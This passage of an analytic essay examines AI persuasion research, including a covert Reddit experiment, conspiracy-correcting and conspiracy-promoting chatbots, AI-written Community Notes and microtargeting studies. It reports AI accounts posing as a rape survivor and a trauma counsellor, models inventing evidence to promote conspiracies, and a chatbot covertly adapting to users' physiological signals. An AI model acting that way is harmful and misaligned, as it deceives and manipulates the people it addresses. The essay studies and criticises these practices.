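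*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' abstract, describes how the system worked. The system discarded posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third condition used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies, had a model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

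404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the profiling model's instructions, which said that the model need not worry about privacy and that the users had given informed consent, though they had not.

The accounts did not disclose that they were machines, and they also claimed false human identities. According to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*), one posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment began, "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape", and described events from when the supposed author was 15.

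The personalised comments earned deltas 18 per cent of the time (13 to 25), the generic ones 17 per cent (12 to 23) and those in the forum's own style 9 per cent (5 to 14). Comments by ordinary users earned them about 3 per cent of the time. The researchers reported that no user had suggested the comments came from an AI. Reddit, however, told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

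The results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had deleted the rest. A delta records only that someone found an argument convincing that day. Because no account disclosed that it was an AI, the experiment can't show how much the concealment or the invented life stories contributed.

The university's ethics committee received the proposal in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from the "values based arguments" in the approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

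The researchers told the moderators about the work in March 2025, after most of it was done. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said it couldn't forbid publication. The university added that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance.

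In late April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and gave up the dataset. The university promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before such experiments.

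The researchers argued that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The first point has some force. A good argument about teachers' pay is equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it, and readers can examine it for themselves. But the defence could at most justify not disclosing the use of AI, and it doesn't explain why a bot needed to claim it had been raped. Readers take personal testimony on trust as evidence, and here it was false, so those comments would count as manipulation even on an account that doesn't require AI to be labelled.

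In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, sets out when researchers may study people without their consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, no other method must be able to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify going without consent. Participants must also be told about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist probably failed the first condition. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. Late disclosure lets people withdraw their data, but it doesn't change the fact that they were misled during the conversation.

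### Naming the tactic as it happens

Disclosure had a far larger effect in an experiment that revealed the aim and the technique during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. A click highlighted the phrase and explained how it might influence the reader and what aim it might serve.

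People without the notices moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the view the chatbot was promoting, while people with them moved 3.3 points. Those with the notices also thought the advice was more biased and were less inclined to act on it, though their willingness to act fell less than their opinion of the chatbot.

General knowledge about AI seems a poor substitute for such specific warnings. Participants rated their AI literacy at 4.1 out of 5 on average and most used AI every week, yet those without the tags shifted substantially. A short lesson could still help. John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled many older experiments on preparing people to resist persuasion and found a modest benefit.

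Two features of the design make the result hard to interpret. The chatbot was instructed to back off when a user resisted, so it may have put less pressure on some of the people who saw tags. Every chatbot in the experiment was also manipulative, so someone who disbelieved anything with a warning on it would have done very well. Testing whether the tags improve judgement or only spread distrust would require attaching them to some honest advice too.

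The tags were also based on unusually good information, the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two people who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A health service could build such tags for its own messages because it knows what its software is doing, but a patient trying to protect herself from somebody else's chatbot doesn't have that access.

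### If it works just as well when people know

Suppose version B brings in just as many patients after the clinic explains why it books ahead. One could conclude that the booking was never manipulative, because if it had relied on concealment, the explanation should have weakened its effect. On this view, a patient who knows about the technique and keeps the appointment has accepted it, perhaps because she takes the default as sensible advice from people who know about flu. The same reasoning applies to the labelling experiment. The quality of an argument for paying college athletes has little to do with who wrote it, so a reader who weighs the reasons should ignore the label. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which one open conversation was far more effective than a hidden campaign, also shows that strong persuasion doesn't need secrecy.

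The other conclusion is that disclosure doesn't stop an influence from being manipulative. People can know about an influence and still be unable to resist it, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them. In 2005 Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some of the advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because disclosing it made them feel entitled to. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

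The case that disclosure makes influence legitimate is strongest for an accurate argument labelled as AI-generated, because a reader who can check the facts has everything she needs to judge it. The case is weakest for guilt and nagging, which never relied on secrecy. Defaults are hard to judge, since a patient may keep an appointment because she trusts the clinic or because she never gets round to cancelling.

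An experiment could separate these conclusions. In the test comparing patients' wishes in summer with what they do in winter, the health service could send some patients version B with the explanation, some version B without it, and others an invitation to book for themselves. If the explained booking mainly brings in people who had said they wanted the vaccine, the first conclusion looks right for this message. If it brings in just as many who had said they didn't, and they later wish they had cancelled, explaining the technique hasn't protected them. The service could also pay a few volunteers to try to choose as if there were no booking. If they try and fail, their knowing about the influence doesn't mean they have accepted it.

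To test whether a label gets people to think about a message's arguments, researchers need to vary the quality of the arguments, as Petty and Cacioppo did with the compulsory exam, as well as the label. Gallegos and colleagues used only one message for each policy, so we can't tell from their results whether readers weighed the evidence or were impressed by the look of it. If a labelled message with weak reasons persuades people as much as one with good reasons, the label has identified the source without getting people to think about what they are reading.

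## Can correcting a false belief be manipulation?

Whether a correction is manipulative depends partly on how it works. A health service that tells a patient the flu jab cannot give her flu seems to be doing the opposite of manipulating her, since she ends up knowing something true. But it could also bring her to the same belief by lying to her, nagging her or frightening her. The most detailed evidence on how corrections work comes from experiments on conspiracy theories.

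### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists had long assumed that evidence has little effect, because believers want the theory to be true or treat every counterargument as part of the plot. Each of the 2,190 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, answering the participant's own reasons, and the participant rated the statement again.

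Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. People also became less convinced of conspiracies the conversation had not covered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false.

More questionably, the researchers introduced the model as a neutral AI system, although they had instructed it to change people's minds. If the effect depended on that description, it would be a clear case of hidden influence.

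### Facts, rapport or authority

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the dialogue with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment:* nothing | 10.9 |
| Told people the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
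| Told the AI to be brief | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment:* nothing | 14.6 |
| Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Replaced it with a chat about something unrelated | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only removing the evidence made a clear difference. Without it, the model told stories and asked people to consider the feelings of those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11, but these appeals achieved little. Rapport also seems to have mattered little, since the versions told to be brief or merely to inform had much less of it and worked about as well.

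Disclosing the persuasive aim did not detectably weaken the effect. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so disclosure may still weaken the effect moderately.

Perceived authority plays a small part at most. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with low trust still moved by 10.7 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", whom many assumed to be human. In both groups, belief in conspiracies fell by about 10 points and other poorly supported beliefs by about 5. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce belief in health conspiracies despite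 being perceived as AI.

A health service therefore has little reason to invent a fellow patient like Sam in version F to correct a false belief, and it may not need a chatbot at all. In 2025 Neil Sehgal and colleagues tested short chatbot conversations on 930 parents who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine. The conversations made parents more willing to vaccinate than no message did, but no more willing than reading official health material did. Two weeks later the chatbots' effect had faded, but the reading material's had lasted.

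These dialogues are closer to rational persuasion than most of the influences philosophers worry about. Like conversations with the political chatbots, though, they contain more claims than a reader can easily check, about 26 per conversation in the original version and 18 in the brief one. The brief version was not detectably less effective, so a sender can keep a correction short.

### The same method in reverse

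Even if people respond to evidence, the method can also work for senders who are promoting falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively.

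The participants were poor judges of which chatbot to trust. In the first experiment, they thought the one promoting the conspiracy gave stronger arguments and more new information. Even the chatbot arguing against the conspiracy got 11.8 per cent of its checkable claims wrong, so some of the people who talked to it moved towards the truth partly because of false claims.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a conspiracy theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In some conversations, it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even when it argued for the theory as instructed, it was much less persuasive than before.

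The remaining 4.6 points matter because a model can mislead with true statements, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. Psychologists call this paltering. A fact-checker who goes through such a message claim by claim may find nothing wrong.

The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time, all explicitly permitted to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. So whether this technology favours truth depends heavily on how its developers build it.

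Some results suggested that truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a conspiracy moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation correcting the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. In the last experiment, arguments against a conspiracy also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online than arguments for it did. But these participants were undecided and received the correction immediately, whereas someone misled at home may never receive one.

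### Notes under other people's posts

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, but people who post on X (formerly Twitter) can be corrected without asking. Volunteers there propose short Community Notes on misleading posts and rate each other's proposals. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Since September 2025 software has also been able to propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) built an AI writer at SpaceXAI, which runs the system, and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 their AI writer wrote 52 per cent of the notes that raters approved for display. A month earlier the news site Indicator had found that eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told the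 site that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

The software selects which posts to write about, guided by users' requests, but human raters decide which notes appear. Everyone can see the note, including the post's author. An AI label appears on the rating form and on the note's detail page, so someone who only glances at the note may not realise that software wrote it.

Raters also find most of the errors. Before they see a note, automatic filters try to reject bad drafts, and one filter compares the post with screenshots of the cited sources. Much of the rest of the system predicts whether people will find a note helpful, and SpaceXAI trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful before, which is a little like training AdLlama on clicks. Approval from people who usually disagree is a far better sign of accuracy than a click, but those people can still share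 a mistaken belief.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and published 1,614 notes. Raters across the political spectrum preferred them to human notes. When raters found fault, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0 per cent against 22.6), but they called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6 per cent against 25.7), in many cases because the software had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

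R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of seven months of data, found that among notes with a final verdict, raters had approved 88.8 per cent of those written by AI and 68.5 per cent of those written by humans. These figures measure raters' approval rather than the notes' accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate, but that study was done before AI writers joined.

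A mistaken note could do real damage. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that reposts drop by 46 per cent once a note appears, and this presumably holds for accurate posts too. Mistaken notes seem to be uncommon, though. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Fewer than 2 per cent of the posts Grok judged accurate displayed a note calling them misleading.

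Wack and Warren are more concerned that X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is true, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them for the posts in the study. Earlier experiments they cite found that fact-checks and similar measures can make people doubt true information as well as false. A system that only points out falsehoods may therefore correct each one properly and still leave readers too sceptical.

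X has also let people improve AI drafts directly. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Revisions helped most when a contributor had challenged the draft's main claim, which suggests that some serious errors get fixed. But too few people took part, and these notes reached the public less often than notes written by people or AI alone.

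### Asking a chatbot to check a post

Users can also reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer within seconds. The person who asks knows that a chatbot is answering, but the person who wrote the post hasn't asked for anything. Grok alone determines what is false, and no one rates its answer before it appears, so people learn of an error only if someone notices it and objects.

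Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity in eight months. Wack and Warren report from a later version of that work that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9 per cent of 188 posts, close to the 59.3 per cent on which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Breaking news is harder to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties when fake footage of air strikes was flooding X.

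Grok's answers are also hard to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 per cent named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Readers of answers without a named source or link have to trust the verdict, even when it is right.

### Bots that rebuke and adverts that redirect

In 2017 Kevin Munger used Twitter accounts he controlled to rebuke men who had used a racist slur. The men used the slur less afterwards only if the account appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. The request to stop was reasonable, but its success depended on the status of a person Munger had invented.

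Even accurate replies can do harm. In 2021 Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues had human-looking bots reply with a fact-check link to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Afterwards those users shared more partisan material from less reliable sources, and their language became more toxic. Public correction may have embarrassed them and made them think less about accuracy.

Tailoring the reply doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment reported by Dominik Bär and colleagues in 2024, with 2,664 people who had posted hateful messages, a standard warning about consequences reduced later hate speech. Replies that a language model tailored to each post did not, and may have backfired.

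In such experiments, the researchers, or software they set up, decide which posts are false or hateful. Recipients can see the reply but may not know that a bot sent it or that they are in a study. If the software mistakes a quotation for an insult, the error may go unnoticed unless the recipient complains.

Redirecting people to other material is a gentler approach. In 2016 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, placed adverts beside searches that suggested sympathy for Islamic State. The adverts linked to existing videos, such as testimony from defectors, that undercut the group's recruiting claims. Jigsaw and its partners chose the search terms and the videos. A person who clicked could see the content of the videos, but not that someone had picked them to change his mind.

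About 320,000 people watched the videos in eight weeks. In a study of a later American version, RAND researchers found that people clicked on the adverts about as often as on ordinary ones, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the videos had changed anyone's views. A student researching terrorism would see the same adverts, though that mistake does her almost no harm.

### Does truth excuse the method?

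There is a serious case for correcting a false belief even by a trick. A patient who thinks the flu vaccine causes flu is already deciding on bad information, and perhaps somebody misled her. Leaving her alone does not protect her judgement. If a trick replaces her false belief with a true one, her next decision will rest on better information. Judged by its outcome alone, the trick would be a success.

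But suppose Sam, the bot in version F, tells the patient: "I used to think that too, until my sister, who's a nurse, explained there's no live virus in it." She now believes something true because of a sister who doesn't exist. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions are useful but tend to run away unless one ties them down with reasons. If she finds out about Sam, she loses her reason for the belief and may reasonably distrust the clinic. On Noggle's account, this is still manipulation even though the conclusion is true.

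The sender may also be mistaken. In March 2020 the World Health Organization tweeted as a "FACT" that Covid-19 was not airborne. It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. The organization was presumably sincere, but so are many people who spread conspiracy theories. A rule that lets people use trickery to correct false beliefs will in practice let anyone do so who feels certain they are right.

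So it makes sense to prefer methods that work less well when the sender is wrong. Accurate evidence has this property to some degree, since limiting GPT-4o to true claims reduced its persuasiveness far more when promoting conspiracies than when refuting them. A made-up nurse is equally useful whether the sender is right or wrong. The benefit might still justify a trick in an emergency, as it may have for Tonya's friend.

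### Contested questions and official corrections

If a healthy 30-year-old believes the injected vaccine contains live virus, the health service can correct her factual error. Whether she should have the vaccine also depends on how she weighs a sore arm against a small risk of serious illness. If the health service presents "you should have the vaccine" as a correction of her "mistake", it is advocating while claiming only to inform.

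Automated systems can easily treat a disputed question as a settled one. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, GPT-4o judged whether a participant's belief conflicted with expert opinion and then argued against the belief. That is reasonable for astrology, but on a question that divides experts, it would let one model decide which answer counts as expert opinion and then argue for it.

Public bodies deserve extra scrutiny because they have power over the people they correct and often have a stake in the answer. A health service is well placed to correct a patient's claim about viruses, but much less well placed to correct her complaint that its waiting lists are growing. In Singapore, a minister can order someone to attach a correction to a post, and that person must ask the same minister to reconsider before going to court. In 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down an Indian rule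 that would have let a government unit identify statements about the government's own business as false.

Advocacy can also make later corrections less effective. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people who had heard that the chatbot was politically biased were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Patients who come to see a clinic as partisan may also stop believing what it says about side effects.

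### What a legitimate correction would need

Someone receiving a correction should be able to check its sources, see how certain the sender is, and find out who is responsible for it. They should also have a right of reply that can get the correction changed. These conditions make a wrong correction easier to discover, though they don't guarantee that a correction is true.

| System | Checkable sources | Stated uncertainty | Identifiable sender | Right of reply |
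|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental AI dialogues | Partly, but many claims at once | Not required | Yes, though some hid the aim | Can argue back during the chat |
| AI-written Community Notes | Yes, every AI note R Street studied had a link | Limited, only notes calling a post misleading can appear | Usually a pseudonym | Yes, through ratings and requests for review |
| Grok's replies | In under a third of answers | Sometimes, about a fifth of verdicts were mixed | Yes | Can answer back, with no formal review |
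| Bots posing as people | Sometimes a link | Rarely | No | Can answer back, perhaps to nobody |
| Redirecting adverts | Viewers can judge the videos | Rarely | Often unclear | None built in |

Community Notes do best on sources and replies but poorly on showing who wrote a note. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that the most prolific writer was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, a name X had generated at random. SpaceXAI lists its own accounts in its published code, but few readers will look there. R Street notes that X has not documented who operates the AI accounts.

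The health service could meet all four conditions in one text: "The injected flu vaccine contains no live virus, so it cannot give you flu. You may ache or feel feverish for a day or two, and some vaccinated people still catch flu. Read the evidence here, or reply to ask our nurse, Ana Ruiz." Mentioning aches matters because a patient who felt ill after last year's jab has a real experience to explain, and a flat denial would ignore it. The service would also have to limit the text to people being offered the injection. Some children instead receive a nasal spray that does contain weakened live virus, so if the software sent their parents this text, it would mislead them about their child's vaccine.

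## Does targeting turn persuasion into manipulation?

Targeting means using data about people to decide who receives a message or how to word it. Sending the text about live virus only to people being offered the injection is targeting, and it keeps the message accurate. Version E also uses targeting when the software works out which patients are anxious about illness and writes to them about lying awake at night. Much of the argument about targeting comes from treating these two uses as one practice.

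### Four kinds of targeting

The simplest kind of targeting selects who receives a message without changing its wording. A clinic can do this with two spreadsheet columns, age and vaccination date. Political campaigns use more data. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* (2026) describes a Dutch foundation that worked for over 70 political parties and combined polls with municipal data to find likely supporters.

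More refined systems predict who will respond. The sender texts a random half of a sample, leaves the other half alone, and trains a model to estimate how much the text raises each person's chance of booking, which marketers call uplift. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of booking either way has an uplift of zero and isn't worth texting, while someone whose chance would rise from 20 to 35 per cent has an uplift of 15 points and goes near the top of the list.

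A second kind of targeting matches the content to what people have said about themselves. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked participants for details such as their age, education and party. A web application inserted up to nine of these into GPT-4's instructions, and the model immediately wrote a 200-word political message for that person. The model had to predict what, say, a religious woman of 60 would find convincing, but it didn't have to uncover any hidden traits.

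To match a message's style to someone's personality, advertisers usually have to predict that personality, because they rarely have the person's test results. Software can predict traits such as extraversion or openness to new experiences from likes, posts or card spending. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites research in which personality estimates based on 300 Facebook likes were more accurate than those made by the person's spouse.

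Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested the next step, which is using a trait to tailor a message. In their last study, they used participants' scores from earlier questionnaires to find the trait on which each person was furthest from average, then asked ChatGPT for an advertisement to suit it. Someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness would get an ad for a person low in conscientiousness. A company that had to infer the scores from likes would make more mistakes, so its ads would fit less well.

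The fourth kind exploits a passing state, such as distress, through the timing or wording of a message. Simchon and colleagues mention reports that Facebook had technology to detect when teenagers felt "worthless", though the company apparently never offered it to advertisers. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, built a chatbot that adapts during a conversation. A virtual-reality headset recorded the user's heart rate and pupil size. After each reply, the software calculated how much these had varied since the chatbot's last message and passed the result to GPT-4 Turbo, along with the user's resting levels. The researchers instructed the model to infer the user's state, choose a tone to suit it, and not mention the signals.

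Version E could be either of the last two kinds. If the patient has asked the symptom checker about illness every week for a year, the software has probably identified a lasting tendency to worry, but if she asked ten questions last night, it may have detected only a temporary worry.

### Why the early experiments disagreed

In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeting ads by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the ad that worked best overall. MIT News' *Study* describes how they first showed more than 23,000 Americans video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, while a control group got only basic information. They used the results to train a model that picks an ad for each person, then tested its choices on over 5,000 more people, some of whom saw the best overall ad instead. Adding more attributes didn't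 help, and the benefit of targeting differed a lot between the two issues.

In a study published in January 2024, Simchon and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate real political ads from Facebook. People found ads slightly more persuasive when the style better matched their own openness to experience. The effect was weaker for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness, and narrowly missed statistical significance for ads by the older GPT-3. From a simulation of a large audience, they estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But "persuade" here means getting someone to rate the ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale, which is much less than changing their vote.

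A month later, Matz and colleagues reported 33 tests with products and political appeals. The effect was in the expected direction in 30 of them and statistically significant in 20. In June, Hackenburg and Margetts reported that GPT-4's targeted messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage from targeting in their 2025 experiments.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared targeted messages with different things. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment shows how much this matters, since it included three comparisons at once. Some people saw no persuasive message, some saw a message tailored to attributes they didn't have, and some saw the best generic message GPT-4 could write. Averaged over four issues, the targeted messages moved people by 4.83 points relative to no message, the wrongly targeted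 ones by 3.12 and the generic ones by 6.20. Subtracting gives the apparent benefit of targeting:

| Targeted message compared with | Average of four issues | Support for NATO |
|---|---|---|
| No message | +4.83 | +5.62 |
| A message tailored to the wrong attributes | +1.71* | +4.66 |
| The best generic message | −1.37* | −2.75 |

An asterisk marks differences that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second and third rows cover the same NATO messages, but a reader who saw only the second would conclude that targeting works very well, and one who saw only the third that it backfires.

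The second row is misleading because a badly aimed message can put people off, so comparing a matched message with a mismatched one combines any benefit of a good match with the harm of a bad one. Simchon and colleagues had no generic ads, and most of the tests by Matz and colleagues also compared matched with mismatched messages. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. Their last study did include generic ads. People who saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one, but there was no clear difference for a pair of Nike trainers.

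This can't explain Tappin's result, because he and his colleagues compared targeting with the best single ad and targeting still won. It probably won because their model had learned from thousands of people's reactions which ad worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had only general associations with groups such as Democrats or older people. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 sometimes wrote for a stereotype. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that AI may yet make personalisation more effective, and treat their result as a possible lower bound.

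David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling products can see who buys and keep improving its targeting, while a campaign seldom finds out how anyone voted. A health service clinic is more like the company, because it knows who booked.

### What the newer studies add

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81 per cent higher than for a human debater without such facts. This figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of arguing against an AI, so it doesn't show how much targeting adds on its own.

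An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had found that GPT-4 without personal data was not significantly better than humans. Testing whether the data made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, because one result can be significant and another not even when the gap between them could easily be chance. The 2025 article reported that this difference was significant, but Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in September 2026 because they had made a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to more than a doubling. The much larger levers experiments found a gain from tailoring of less than half a point.

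*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used both of the stricter comparisons, this time with real money. Each participant read six short posts from cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. A language model and human writers had each written generic posts and posts for 24 types of reader, defined by age, sex, politics and religion. Two of the six posts were generic, two were written for the participant's own type, and two were written for a different type.

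In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalised posts received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts and 11.0 per cent for falsely personalised ones. The gain from personalisation was real but worth about a quarter of a cent. The language model's posts were the same in both experiments. Readers in the second rated its personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 against 4.94 out of 7), but rated its falsely personalised posts lower, at 4.55. A sender can therefore lose more by guessing wrong about people than they would gain by guessing right.

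A chatbot that gets to know someone over several days might have more influence than a single post. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them. Over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more useful, by about the same amount. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow its advice than the third group. The questionnaire group may have found the chatbot's familiarity presumptuous, but that can't explain the result in the other personalised group, whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet.

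The chatbot in this study wasn't trying to sell anything or win an argument, so the results provide little evidence about targeted persuasion. They may be more useful for understanding how senders get data. When the chatbot had a memory, the amount people revealed about themselves grew faster than in the control group, yet they didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues also told the model to use only what people had stated and not to speculate, so they did not test the kind of inference that version E relies on.

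Wei and colleagues tested inference from heart-rate and pupil data. Each of their 24 participants had four conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. The chatbot received the data in two of the conversations, but participants didn't learn this until halfway through the experiment. In the first half, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the data (53 per cent) and in 12 of 46 without (26 per cent).

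These effects are large for such short conversations, but the comparison is again a problem. When the researchers removed the data, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data (68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, against 92 per cent), so people may have responded to a more assertive style. The researchers did not check whether the chatbot had inferred people's emotions correctly. With only 24 participants from one university's circle, the results justify a bigger experiment but do not show that chatbots can infer people's states from their bodies and use this to persuade them.

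*Persuasion with Large Language Models* suggests asking which kind of personalisation helps and by how much, instead of whether it helps at all. So far, guessing what will persuade someone from their demographic details seems to add little to a good generic message. Learning from people's actual responses can add more, and adapting to their state during the conversation might too. These findings don't apply directly to vaccines. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) warns against applying effect sizes from debates and politics to health, where people may be ill, frightened or used to trusting the source.

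### Finding the people who give way

An average effect near zero can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose version E makes no difference to 950 of 1,000 patients, but raises the chance of booking by 20 percentage points among the 50 most anxious. If the service sends it to everyone, the average effect is one point, and a researcher could easily miss it. If the software sends it only to those 50, the average effect on its recipients is 20 points.

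There is some evidence that political messages affect some groups more than others. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no effect on average but mobilised particular groups of voters. Hackenburg and Margetts found that their targeted messages moved people aged 46 or over more than younger people. But they also review research in which political messages affected people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. If that is typical, age and party are poor guides to who will be persuaded, and a sender would need more revealing data, such as a record of what people ask about at night.

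A person can be easy to persuade without being vulnerable. The top of an uplift list may include a patient who had simply forgotten about the vaccine and another who is too frightened to think clearly. The model can't distinguish them because it learns only from bookings. The text is a useful reminder for the first patient, but sending it to the second may be what Susser and his co-authors mean by targeting and exploiting a weakness. The EU AI Act has a rule against exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty, but it may not cover a frightened patient who is 40, healthy and well paid.

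So the health service can't treat a high response as proof that it has found the people who most need the message. Someone has to find out why people respond, for instance by phoning a few of them.

### Messages nobody else sees

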